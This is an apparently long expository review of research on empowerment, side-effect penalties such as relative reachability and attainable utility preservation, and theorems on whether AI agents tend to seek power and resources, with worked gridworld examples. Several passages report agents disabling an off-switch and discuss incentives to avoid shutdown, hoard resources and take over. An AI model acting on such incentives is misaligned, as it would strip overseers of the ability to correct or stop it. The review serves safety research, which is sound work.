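The argument fails when the agent counts only what it can reach in n steps. If it moves from s to t in one step, anything within n steps of t is within n + 1 steps of s, but may not be within n steps of s. The move can therefore bring new outcomes into range.

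The gate from the closet example shows the effect on spending. The agent now holds its coin at the east end of a corridor three cells long and one cell wide. The gate works as before and leads into a five-by-five-cell hall, at the middle of one side. The agent can move or wait.

If n = 2 and only locations count, the agent can reach seven cells. Three are in the corridor, including the one it stands in, and four are in the hall (the first cell beyond the gate and its three neighbours). Once it has spent the coin and is just inside the hall, it can reach eleven, nine in the hall and two in the corridor. Empowerment rises from 2.81 to 3.46 bits, so the agent spends the coin, while the coin counter would again stay where it is.

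The table gives the number of outcomes for longer horizons. The third column is for an agent whose sensor also reports whether it has the coin, so being in the corridor with the coin and being there without it count as two outcomes.

| Horizon | In the corridor with the coin, counting locations | In the corridor with the coin, counting locations and the coin | Just inside the hall, coin spent (either count) |
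|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| 3 | 12 | 14 | 17 |
| 4 | 17 | 20 | 22 |
| 5 | 22 | 25 | 26 |
| 6 | 26 | 29 | 28 |
| 7 or more | 28 | 31 | 28 |

An agent that counts only locations pays at horizons up to six. From seven on it is indifferent, because it can reach every cell from either side of the gate. An agent that also observes its coin pays only at horizons up to five. Paying would permanently remove three outcomes, the three corridor cells with the coin still in hand, and from a horizon of six the gain in hall cells no longer makes up for that loss. With no step limit, this agent never pays. It keeps the coin it has but, by the argument above, has no reason to get another.

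A limited horizon can also make the agent collect. Suppose the coin is at the far end of the corridor and the agent starts at the gate with nothing. The nearest hall cell is five moves away: two to fetch the coin, two to return and one to go through. The agent counts the locations it can reach within four steps and always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest count. At the gate it counts three cells, but one step towards the coin it counts four, because the nearest hall cell is now in range. It counts seven with the coin in hand, then 12 and 17 as it carries the coin back, and 22 once it has paid and gone in. Because the count rises at every step, the agent fetches the coin, carries it back and spends it.

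An agent with no step limit could always have fetched the coin and reached the hall, so holding the coin only brings the hall cells nearer. Discounting gives nearer cells more weight, so it acts much like a step limit without a sharp cut-off. With γ = 0.9, the first hall cell counts for 0.59 when the coin is at the far end of the corridor and 0.90 when the agent is at the gate with the coin in hand.

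### When the coin might disappear

So far the coin has stayed where it was until the agent took it. Suppose instead that a coin on the floor has a one in ten chance of vanishing at each step, while a coin in the agent's hand is safe. The agent has no step limit. If it sets off at once, it has an 81 per cent chance of reaching the coin in time and so being able to enter the hall. If it waits one step first, the chance is 73 per cent, and if it waits ten steps, it is 28 per cent. To keep the hall within reach, the agent now has to collect the coin soon.

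This is consistent with the shrinking-set argument, which has a version for uncertain worlds. The agent's best chance of ever reaching a given state can't rise on average, whatever the agent does, because that chance already assumes the best possible next move. Walking to the coin keeps the average at 81 per cent, since the chance rises to certainty about four times in five and falls to zero otherwise. Waiting lowers the average, so the agent collects the coin to prevent a loss. It would do the same if the threat were a rival instead of decay.

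If the agent can also lose coins it is holding, it has a reason to spend them. With no step limit, an agent that counts only the locations it can reach is indifferent between holding its coin at the gate and paying, since it can reach 28 cells either way. If the held coin has a one in ten chance of disappearing at each step, paying still secures all 28 cells, while waiting one step leaves 28 cells nine times in ten and only the three corridor cells otherwise, an average of 25.5.

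Noise gives the agent a reason to carry spare coins. If the gate takes one coin in five without opening, one coin gives an 80 per cent chance of getting through, two give 96 per cent and three give 99.2 per cent. The agent can leave the spares on the floor if they are safe there and it can always come back for them. If they might vanish, it should pick them up before trying the gate, although each extra coin improves its chances by less than the one before.

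*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) reports this kind of collecting in a gridworld. The agent got an extra reward for its ability to carry out possible future tasks, where each task is to reach one particular state and a state N steps away counts for γ^N. In the sushi restaurant gridworld, a conveyor belt moves a dish one square after every action, and a person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent's actual task is to reach a goal square. It went straight there without the extra reward, but with the reward it took the dish off the belt in every episode, because no future task can involve the sushi once somebody has eaten it.

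The reward did not single out food. The same paper includes a small calculation showing how easily this behaviour arises. Suppose the world will move irreversibly from one state to another unless the agent prevents it. The agent gains by preventing the change whenever the first state's probability of being the future task is more than (1 − γ) times the second's. With γ = 0.99, the agent prevents the change unless the second state is at least a hundred times as likely as the first to be the future task.

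### Relative reachability penalises losses

The sushi agent compares a world where it interferes with one where it has fewer options, even though it isn't responsible for the loss. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, had already proposed a penalty that takes this into account. It compares the current state s with a baseline b, such as the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing:

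d(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ over x of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states and the sum runs over every state x. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s, which is the average of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to reach x by the best route. With γ = 1, reachability is the chance of ever reaching x. The maximum with zero counts every increase as zero, so the penalty d is the average loss of reachability. The agent's total reward is its task reward minus β × d, where the designer chooses the weight β.

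In the corridor, with the coin observed and γ = 1, paying at the gate puts three of the 31 states out of reach. The penalty is 3/31, or about 0.1, and a modest task reward in the hall would outweigh it. In the ten-cell room, picking up a coin that the agent can't put down carries a penalty of 0.5, because half the states become unreachable. If the agent can drop the coin anywhere, there is no penalty for picking it up. Relative reachability therefore discourages stockpiling only when collecting something puts some other state out of reach.

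Relative reachability was designed to distinguish small irreversible effects from large ones, and was tested in a gridworld where a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, so the agent can still move it but can't restore the exact starting position. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, has its maximum value for both routes, so the agent took the shorter one. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer route, because a box in the corner makes many more states unreachable. On a scale from 0 for pushing the box into the corner to 1 for the best behaviour, the simpler penalty scored 0 and relative reachability scored close to 1.

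In the sushi restaurant, whether the agent took the dish depended on the baseline. Relative reachability led the agent to take it when Krakovna and colleagues compared the current state with the starting state, but not when they compared it with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, because the person eats the dish in that baseline too. In the 2020 experiments, a baseline likewise reduced interference from one dish per episode to none. A neural-network approximation of the reward, which larger worlds require, was less reliable, and the agent took the dish 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with one.

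Adding a baseline to empowerment wouldn't give the same result as relative reachability, because empowerment depends on how many outcomes the agent can bring about, not on which ones. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could destroy a vase and put a dish of sushi in its place without changing its empowerment, so a penalty for lost empowerment would miss the loss of the vase. Relative reachability counts every lost state, even when the agent gains another in exchange.

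An agent with this kind of penalty can still collect things when its task requires it. Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task reward on puzzles with coins to collect and boxes in the way. With a baseline, this reward gives the same incentives as relative reachability in deterministic worlds. A coin vanishes when the agent takes it, so every pickup is irreversible. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to its starting state lost that reward by collecting coins, and then had no incentive to avoid other irreversible actions. In the two-box puzzle, it pushed both boxes into positions it couldn't undo. The future-task agent collected the coins and went around the boxes.

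### Attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a list of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals the agent might have had. They called the method attainable utility preservation, or AUP. For each auxiliary goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could get for that goal if it took action a in state s and then did its best. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward is:

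r_AUP(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × [Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|] / [Σ Q_i(s, ∅)]

The first term is the task reward and λ is the weight of the penalty. The numerator adds up how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve each auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing. The denominator is the agent's total ability to achieve those goals if it does nothing, which keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

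The penalty uses the absolute value of the difference, so gains count as much as losses. Take an agent beside a coin it doesn't need for its task, with two auxiliary goals. If it does nothing, it can get 0.5 on the first goal and 1 on the second, for a total of 1.5. Picking up the coin raises the first figure to 0.9 and leaves the second unchanged. Dividing the change of 0.4 by the total of 1.5 and multiplying by λ = 0.67, the value used in the experiments, gives a penalty of about 0.18. Under a rule that counts only losses, the penalty would be zero. An AUP agent takes the coin only if doing so adds more than about 0.18 to its task reward.

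Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for becoming more capable so that designers can correct an agent they have given the wrong reward. If the agent is about to be shut down, evading the shutdown greatly increases what it can achieve compared with doing nothing. A penalty for losses alone would allow this.

One experiment put agents in a gridworld with an off-switch that ended the episode after two steps, too soon for the agent to reach its goal, unless the agent disabled it. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) left the switch alone. Relative reachability and a version of AUP that penalised only losses in the ability to achieve auxiliary goals both disabled it. Full AUP also behaved best in each of the other four worlds, which tested for trapping a crate, bumping into a person, undoing a finished task and blocking a moving pallet. The auxiliary goals were 30 randomly generated reward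 functions, though five were enough in the crate world.

Krakovna and colleagues also ran an off-switch test, using what would have happened without the agent as the baseline. With a relative reachability penalty, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty ignored gains and left the switch alone when the penalty counted them. AUP's measure produced the same pattern, so the behaviour in this test depended on how gains were treated rather than on whether the measure used states or reward functions. The researchers warn that penalising gains can also discourage changes the designer wants.

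These experiments support a penalty on gains, but none of the five worlds has a resource that the agent could stockpile. AUP's formula implies that it discourages stockpiling, but only up to a point. The penalty is a proportion of current ability, so an equal gain is penalized less when the agent is already more capable. Once further coins make no auxiliary goal easier, there is no penalty for taking them, and an agent whose task reward is money could keep collecting.

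The choice of baseline also affects whether the agent holds coins. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent is penalised at every step for any extra coins it has, which gives it a reason to get rid of them. AUP compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment, so it penalises the agent once for acquiring a coin and not for holding it afterwards.

### Objections to the two penalties

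Doing nothing isn't always a sensible baseline. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent driving on a motorway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. Krakovna and colleagues reply that the baseline should represent what happens by default, not what is safe, and that it is meant to exclude events the agent didn't cause. That reply works for a restaurant with its own conveyor belt, but it is less convincing for the car, because if the baseline already includes a crash, comparing against it won't reveal what else the agent breaks.

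The two main baselines also fail in opposite ways. Suppose an agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the intact vase counts as a continuing deviation, so the agent may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. This is why Turner and colleagues compare one action at a time. But suppose an agent opens a door on its way to the shops, letting in a wind that will knock over a vase. Under their method, it is penalized when it opens the door. After that, the vase would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

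Krakovna and colleagues prefer the baseline in which the agent never acted, and would prevent the first problem by continuing to reward the agent for a task after it is finished. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off, since it would lose that reward. They consider the choice of baseline an unsolved problem.

Another objection is that both penalties measure the size of a change, not whether it is good or bad. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller minimises the mass of waste released, so it might choose a process that releases a small amount of toxic waste over one that releases a larger amount of harmless oxygen. AUP can avoid this if its auxiliary goals reflect what people value, but then somebody has to specify those values, which the random goals were supposed to make unnecessary.

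The penalty's weight, λ, is also hard to set. In the AUP gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty is then exactly λ, so the agent gets 1 − λ for finishing. That leaves 0.33 when λ = 0.67, and the agent never finishes when λ is above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues respond that the useful range may be narrow, so lowering the weight in steps could take the agent directly from doing nothing to doing harm.

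*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reported a larger test, with mixed but encouraging results. It used SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules and the agent can easily disturb them. The system derived a single auxiliary goal from what it observed during random exploration. In the task with the most unpredictable surroundings, AUP earned 11 per cent more reward than the same learning algorithm without a penalty and caused 61 per cent fewer side effects. In a task of removing cells, it caused only about 25 per cent fewer. In another task, with more fragile patterns nearby, it caused 37 per cent fewer side effects but earned less reward. When the penalty's weight was high enough, the agent stopped moving.

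Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents AUP as a way to limit both side effects and power-seeking. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents. It replaces the Q values with scores from several overseers and uses a weight that adjusts automatically as the agent makes mistakes.

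*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that AUP and the future-task reward both protect the agent's own options. Other people benefit only when their options depend on the same things as the agent's, such as a vase that both might want to use. If the agent takes a coin that somebody else needed, AUP penalises the agent for what the coin lets it do, not for the other person's loss.

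## Do the power-seeking theorems turn options into resources?

An option-keeping agent seeks options because it is rewarded for having them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that, under certain conditions, most agents with other rewards would seek options too. Omohundro and Bostrom had made a different claim, that such agents would gather matter, energy and money. The theorems support that claim only if having more of these resources gives an agent more options, as the proofs define them.

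### Averaging over many goals

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Each reward function R represents a goal. The optimal value V*_R(s, γ) is the most discounted reward the agent can expect from R if it starts in state s, so it measures how well the agent can achieve that goal. Their measure of a state, which they write POWER, averages this over many reward functions:

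POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E_R[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

E_R is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't change. The discount weights on later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), so dividing by that sum turns the total into an average reward per step. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

In their main example, the agent starts at a point with three exits. One leads to a shutdown state that it can never leave. Another leads to a small room with two cells, where the agent can stay in the lower cell but must return to it after one step in the upper cell. The third leads to a large room, also with two cells, where the agent can stay in either. Neither room has a way back to the start.

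Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. POWER in the large room is 2/3, because the agent can settle in the better of two cells and the larger of two draws averages 2/3. From the lower cell of the small room, the agent can pick the better cell for the next step, but if it picks the upper one, it has to return on the step after. The lower cell's POWER is therefore (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or 0.59 when γ = 0.9.

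### Swapping the rewards

These values depend on the distribution of reward functions. If it is certain that the agent is rewarded only for being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. To get a more general result, Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same rewards to different states.

The table shows one reward function and the version that swaps the rewards of matching cells in the two rooms. The last two columns give the best long-run average reward in each room. In the small room, the agent can get this best average either by staying in the lower cell or by alternating between the two cells.

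| | Small room, lower cell | Small room, upper cell | Large room, lower cell | Large room, upper cell | Best average, small room | Best average, large room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Swapped | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The original rewards favour the small room and the swapped ones favour the large room. The swap always has this effect on rewards that favour the small room, because the agent can do everything in the large room that it could do in the small one, and can also stay in the upper cell. Rewards that favour the large room may still favour it after the swap. For example, if the small room's cells are worth 0.2 and 0.5 and the large room's are worth 0.3 and 0.6, the large room is better both before and after. So every reward function that favours the small room has a partner that favours the large room, but some that favour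 the large room have no partner that favours the small one.

When rewards are random and independent and the agent maximises its long-run average reward, the large room is best for 47 per cent of reward functions, the small room for 29 per cent and shutdown for 24 per cent. "Most" in these theorems refers to a comparison between two choices, so the large room is best for more reward functions than the small room, but not for a majority of them.

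### What the proofs cover

Turner and colleagues describe an agent's options by how often it would visit each state under each possible policy, with later visits discounted. One state has more options than another if its set of options contains a copy of the other's, meaning that swapping some pairs of states turns the other's set into part of its own. They prove that a state with more options has at least as much POWER under most permutations, whatever the discount factor. They also prove that an action leading to more options tends to be optimal, provided the agent can't reach the states in question by another route.

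They acknowledge that few environments have the symmetries these results need. Their results for γ = 1, where only the long-run average reward matters, apply more widely. In that case, optimal agents tend to end up in larger sets of long-run outcomes and tend not to end up in any particular state where they would stay for good. Shutdown is one such state, so most reward functions favour avoiding it if other such states are available. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the nearest ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

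An action that increases POWER isn't always optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, yet the second action is optimal twice as often. Or suppose an agent can walk straight to either of two gardens, and a coin some way off the path would let it into a third as well. Only the gardens carry any reward, and each is equally likely to be the best. With γ close to 1, fetching the coin raises the agent's POWER from about 2/3 to 3/4, but this is optimal only when the third garden is the best, so for two goals out of three the agent should leave the coin where it is.

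In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They call a decision procedure retargetable if permuting its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. For example, an agent might pick whichever has the highest utility of dying, getting a cherry and getting an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Death has the highest utility in two of them, and a fruit does in the other four. More generally, if permutations can redirect the procedure from a smaller set to a larger one in n distinct ways, at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller.

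The result depends on whether the procedure chooses between actions or final outcomes. At the start of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five actions, including climbing down a ladder. A procedure that picks the first action by its reward will pick one of the other four under most settings. But if climbing down were the only way to survive, a procedure that picks the final outcome by its reward would climb down under most settings, because survival leads to many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning algorithms to be retargetable over outcomes, since useful training must be able to produce agents for many different tasks. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, can't learn to leave the game's first room, so changing its reward won't send it elsewhere.

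This analysis includes objects to collect. An agent that stays in the first room can get a key, and one that explores three more rooms can also get a sword. If the key has a higher reward than the sword and the agent stays, swapping the two rewards makes it leave. But the agent then collects the sword because its reward function is an accumulation reward for particular items, not because the sword is useful.

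In the discussion section of the 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their results and conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of other agents. They say that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Turner goes further in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, where he predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

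### From a larger budget to more end states

The informal case for the conjecture is that money buys options. Somebody with $1,000,000 and two years seems able to reach vastly more end states than somebody with $1,000 and two months, and under the theorems, optimal policies tend to lead towards larger sets of end states. But this comparison relies on several assumptions.

It changes the time as well as the money. In the apple shop, an agent can spend only one coin per step. If each step is a month, an agent with 1,000 coins and two months can end up with zero, one or two apples. With two years, it can end up with any number from zero to 24, whether it has 1,000 coins or 1,000,000, so all the extra outcomes come from the extra time.

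The comparison also assumes that the agent can convert money into different end states. It can do this in the apple shop with no time limit, where one coin allows two end states, with the apple or without it, and ten coins allow eleven. If the agent has to choose between these budgets and all 13 end states have independent random rewards, ten coins is the better choice for 85 per cent of reward functions. In the closet, ten coins open the same gate as one, so the theorems imply no tendency to choose ten.

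Both people in the comparison are given their money. An agent that has to earn it may lose time and other opportunities, and the results for γ = 1 ignore any finite delay. If the agent discounts by 0.9 a month, a reward two years away counts for only 0.08 of its value, compared with 0.81 for a reward two months away. Some of what the agent could have done with $1,000 may also no longer be possible after two years spent accumulating money.

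The last assumption concerns how much each end state counts. Permuting rewards assumes that a goal might depend on any difference between states. Suppose the closet agent can throw coins away, and the hall has 25 cells. With one coin it has 28 possible end states. With ten it can also choose how many useless coins to keep, so it has 271, including the original 28. About 90 per cent of reward functions then strictly favour ten coins over one, although the extra coins open nothing. If goals were only about where the agent is, none would favour ten coins over one. The theorem is correct in both cases, but whether it implies that most goals favour hoarding depends on whether goals distinguish between different numbers of spare coins.

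### How POWER differs from empowerment

Turner and colleagues argue that POWER suits MDPs better than empowerment does. They mainly object that empowerment requires choosing a horizon n, and that the choice is arbitrary because it ignores the agent's discount factor. A longer horizon doesn't necessarily help, since in one of their examples empowerment depends on whether n is even and so does not converge as n grows.

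A hub with four side cells has this property if the agent must leave the hub at every step and return from a side cell on the next. Starting from the hub, the agent could be in any of the four side cells after an odd number of steps, which gives 2 bits, but it is always back at the hub after an even number, which gives 0 bits. POWER, however, approaches 0.65 as γ approaches 1. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the best side cell has an average reward of 0.8 and the hub 0.5, and the agent alternates between them, so it gets the average of the two.

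Their other example compares two states that have the same empowerment at every horizon, though one gives the agent more control over its path. Suppose an agent passes through two stages, each with two cells. In one world it chooses its cell freely at both stages, while in the other its first choice also determines its second cell. The agent can reach two cells at each stage in both worlds, so its empowerment is always 1 bit. But if one cell at each stage holds a reward, only the agent with two free choices can be sure of collecting both. Turner and colleagues concede that empowerment could handle this case if it measured the agent's influence on whole trajectories. The history counts in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' switchboard example work that way.

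The objection to the horizon is fair, but POWER requires choosing a distribution over goals, which empowerment doesn't. POWER also values a growing stock differently. In the apple shop with no time limit, γ = 1 and random rewards, an agent with k coins has k + 1 end states and a POWER of (k + 1)/(k + 2). That is 0.5 with no coins, 0.67 with one, 0.83 with four and 0.99 with a hundred. POWER can never exceed 1 here, whereas empowerment under the any-amount rule grows without limit.

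The millionth coin adds about one trillionth to POWER. If each coin lowered the reward by 0.001 at every step, an agent that had to decide how many to hold before learning its goal would take 30. An agent that already knows its goal takes as many coins as the best end state requires, which could be none or all of them.

POWER also assumes that the agent acts optimally for every goal. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that a person therefore has the power to win. They describe an environment with two sides and an enormous number of actions. On the left, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, there are three end states, but only one action leads to each of two of them. The agent has more POWER on the right, yet a learner will probably find only one end state there and two on the left.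 They therefore define another version of POWER based on what the agent knows how to do. Under that definition, a million dollars may add very little POWER for an agent that has learned to spend it in only one way.

### A model with resources built in

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, 2015) addresses resources more directly by including them in its model. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes the model's environment as a set of separate regions, each of which changes by its own rules. The agent allocates resources among the regions, and its allocation at one step determines what new resources it has at the next.

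A small example of this kind shows why such an agent would use a region it doesn't care about. Suppose the agent has 10 units of energy, and each unit it spends at home adds 1 to its utility. It can also spend 4 units harvesting a distant region and get 6 back. Its utility is 10 if it leaves the region alone and 12 if it harvests first, so it harvests. Because its utility doesn't depend on the state of the region, the agent has no reason to preserve the region.

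The conclusion follows from assumptions that the POWER theorems don't make. Harvesting the region has to yield more energy than it uses, and the agent needs the means to bring the surplus home and enough time to use it there. Extra energy at home must also still be useful. If the agent can use only 10 units, harvesting adds nothing. If it also values the region in its present condition at 3, leaving the region alone is worth 13, which is more than harvesting it is worth. Tarsney considers results of this kind valuable but limited, because they depend on particular rules for the environment, while Bostrom's thesis is about a wide range of situations.

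### When does money help every goal?

Tarsney uses a more general model in which an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and ends at one of several outcomes. From each position in the tree, the agent can bring about a set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and represents ignorance of its goals by drawing its utility function at random. Any assignment of utilities to outcomes must be as likely as its permutations, no assignment can be ruled out in advance, and the agent must care about something.

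Having more power then means having a larger set of lotteries, and Tarsney considers several ways in which one set can be larger than another. If one set includes the other, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends beyond the other in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it. He proves weaker results for sets that can be compared only after permuting the outcomes.

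The coin in the closet is a case of simple inclusion, because it adds the hall but doesn't help an agent that wants the closet. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power could extend an agent's lotteries in every direction. Suppose three outcomes each have a probability of 1/3, and money would let the agent raise the probability of any one to 1/2 and lower the other two to 1/4 each. An agent that values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0 has an expected utility of 0.5 without the money and 0.625 with it, so it would accept up to a 20 per cent risk of the worst outcome for a chance of getting the money. Every agent that prefers some outcome to another would benefit. Of these results, this is the closest to Omohundro's claim about resources, though Tarsney says that treating money as useful for literally any end is highly idealised.

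Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that some definitions make the value of power trivial, since the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up is obviously useful. Tarsney replies that his results imply more than a preference for one free gift over another. They show that agents may take risks to gain power, and that survival and free information are useful for the same reason. But his argument about resources still assumes that a resource expands the agent's set of lotteries in every direction, and that is most of what someone who doubts Omohundro would want proved.

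Real choices usually involve trade-offs, so one set of lotteries rarely includes another. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of every random agent. His proof compares two kinds of control over three outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out any outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/2. The second lets it raise the probability of any outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with two of the outcomes prefers the first kind, which guarantees it one of them, while the second gives it only a 0.8 chance. An agent that is happy with only one outcome prefers the second kind, which gives it a 0.6 chance of that outcome instead of 0.5.

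This makes it hard to predict which resource an agent would collect without knowing its goal. Tarsney thinks predictions would be easier for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost every agent would find that attractive unless it already expected to do very well or would lose a lot by trying. In a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet private life, knowing that power is useful might help very little in predicting what an agent would do.

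### Does usefulness lead to taking everything?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to what people infer from the theorems rather than to the proofs. He separates three claims: that some things help with a wide range of goals, that agents are likely to pursue those things, and that they would pursue them far enough to permanently disempower humanity. He agrees that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

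Omohundro's chess robot values only winning at chess, so nothing in its values gives it a reason not to steal. But a reward function can penalise theft, and maximising that reward would then mean not stealing. The dispute is therefore largely about how likely training is to produce an agent whose values discourage theft. The theorems count reward functions and don't describe how training selects one.

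Thorstad also argues that avoiding shutdown is the wrong premise, because it would explain why an agent already trying to take over is hard to stop, but not why it tries. Turner and colleagues could answer that an agent needs as many resources as possible to keep its options open. Thorstad replies, following Gallow, that disempowering humans could remove options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. And wanting to keep some options isn't the same as wanting to make their survival as likely as possible, which is what would justify seizing more and more matter.

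His Dreamland example challenges the theorems' reliance on counting states. He replaces the shutdown state with a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If there are ten such states, the agent can also stay in any of them, and rewards are random and independent, the share of reward functions that favour this exit rises from 24 to 76 per cent. If the theorems predict behaviour, designers could keep agents out of trouble by giving them a large enough Dreamland. But a sophisticated agent might treat all those states as much the same, in which case counting them doesn't tell us what it would do.

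This is a strong objection to reading the counts as probabilities, and it applies equally to the closet agent's spare coins. It has less force against Tarsney's result for simple inclusion, because an agent that gains new outcomes and loses none can't be worse off, however finely we divide the outcomes. But that result doesn't show how much an agent would give up for the extra outcomes, so it doesn't support taking everything either.

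Thorstad adds that we can't learn from permutations which agents are likely to exist. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her, and that preference is no accident. Adding blackmail and murder to his options hardly makes him more likely to choose one of them. Turner and colleagues partly concede the point, noting that some permutations may be more likely than others and that designers try to specify good reward functions. They add that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't lead to harmful power-seeking.

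Thorstad's case that training will steer agents well enough relies partly on a response from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. When he asked it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it declined to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is evidence that the model understands the moral objection, but weaker evidence of what an agent would do over a long task with real resources at stake.

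### Power-seeking without a further goal

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an idealised agent would seek power for its own sake as well as for reward. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment, weights each by how well it fits past experience, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Self-AIXI, a later variant, learns by predicting its own actions from a weighted mixture of policies instead of searching through every possible plan.

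To Self-AIXI's objective they add a term for how far this mixture, ζ, is from the optimal policy, π*. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same. They then write the agent's variational empowerment, the kind of estimate that uses a decoder, as:

variational empowerment = I(Z; H) − sum of KL(π* ‖ ζ) over the planned steps

Z is the agent's sequence of actions and H is the resulting history. As the agent learns, ζ approaches π* and the divergence falls to zero, so the estimate rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that as an agent becomes optimal, it also maximises its empowerment.

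The equation shows only that the estimate equals I(Z; H) when the error term, the divergence, reaches zero. It doesn't show that I(Z; H) increases. An agent in the closet with no coins could learn the optimal policy perfectly and still have 0 bits of empowerment over its location. A proof that the agent seeks power would have to show that it moves to states where I(Z; H) is high.

The derivation also uses the optimal policy, whereas empowerment requires a maximum over all ways of choosing actions. In a deterministic world, an agent that always takes its single best action follows a sequence that is certain in advance, so the mutual information is zero however many alternatives the agent had. In an uncertain world, the mutual information may be above zero merely because the agent reacts to events it can't control. The history used in the derivation also includes the agent's own actions, which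 leads to the Tragedy of the Greek Gods, where every state looks equally good.

Hayashi and Takahashi report no experiments and describe their results as conceptual. In their example, an agent chooses between two regions with the same short-term reward but different amounts of control. As they say, an agent with a separate bonus for empowerment would choose the region with more control, but their equations don't establish that AIXI has such a bonus. The extra control could also come from something like a dial with 1,024 settings rather than from useful resources.

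## What do option-keeping agents do with materials in gridworlds?

The apple shop and corridor examples predict what an option-keeping agent would do with coins if it could calculate its reward exactly. Researchers have built option-keeping agents and put them in worlds with blocks, lava and food. These agents usually took material to use it soon afterwards, or destroyed it when it was in their way. But they could carry only one block or store energy up to a fixed limit, so they could not build up a large personal stockpile.

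### Objects to push

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues found that a pushable box raised the empowerment of nearby cells, but no agent in that work actually pushed it. They calculated the empowerment of each starting cell and mapped the results. They did the same for a 10-by-10 maze that contained only walls. Depending on where it starts, an agent in the maze can reach between two and five cells in one step (1 to 2.32 bits) and between about 23 and 85 of the 100 cells in ten steps (4.50 to 6.41 bits).

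Cells with high ten-step empowerment tend to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, so an agent that sought high empowerment would head for a well-connected cell. Klyubin and colleagues expect this relationship not to hold if there is a predator. A dead agent's actions have no effect, so its empowerment is zero, and cells near the predator would have low empowerment even if they were central.

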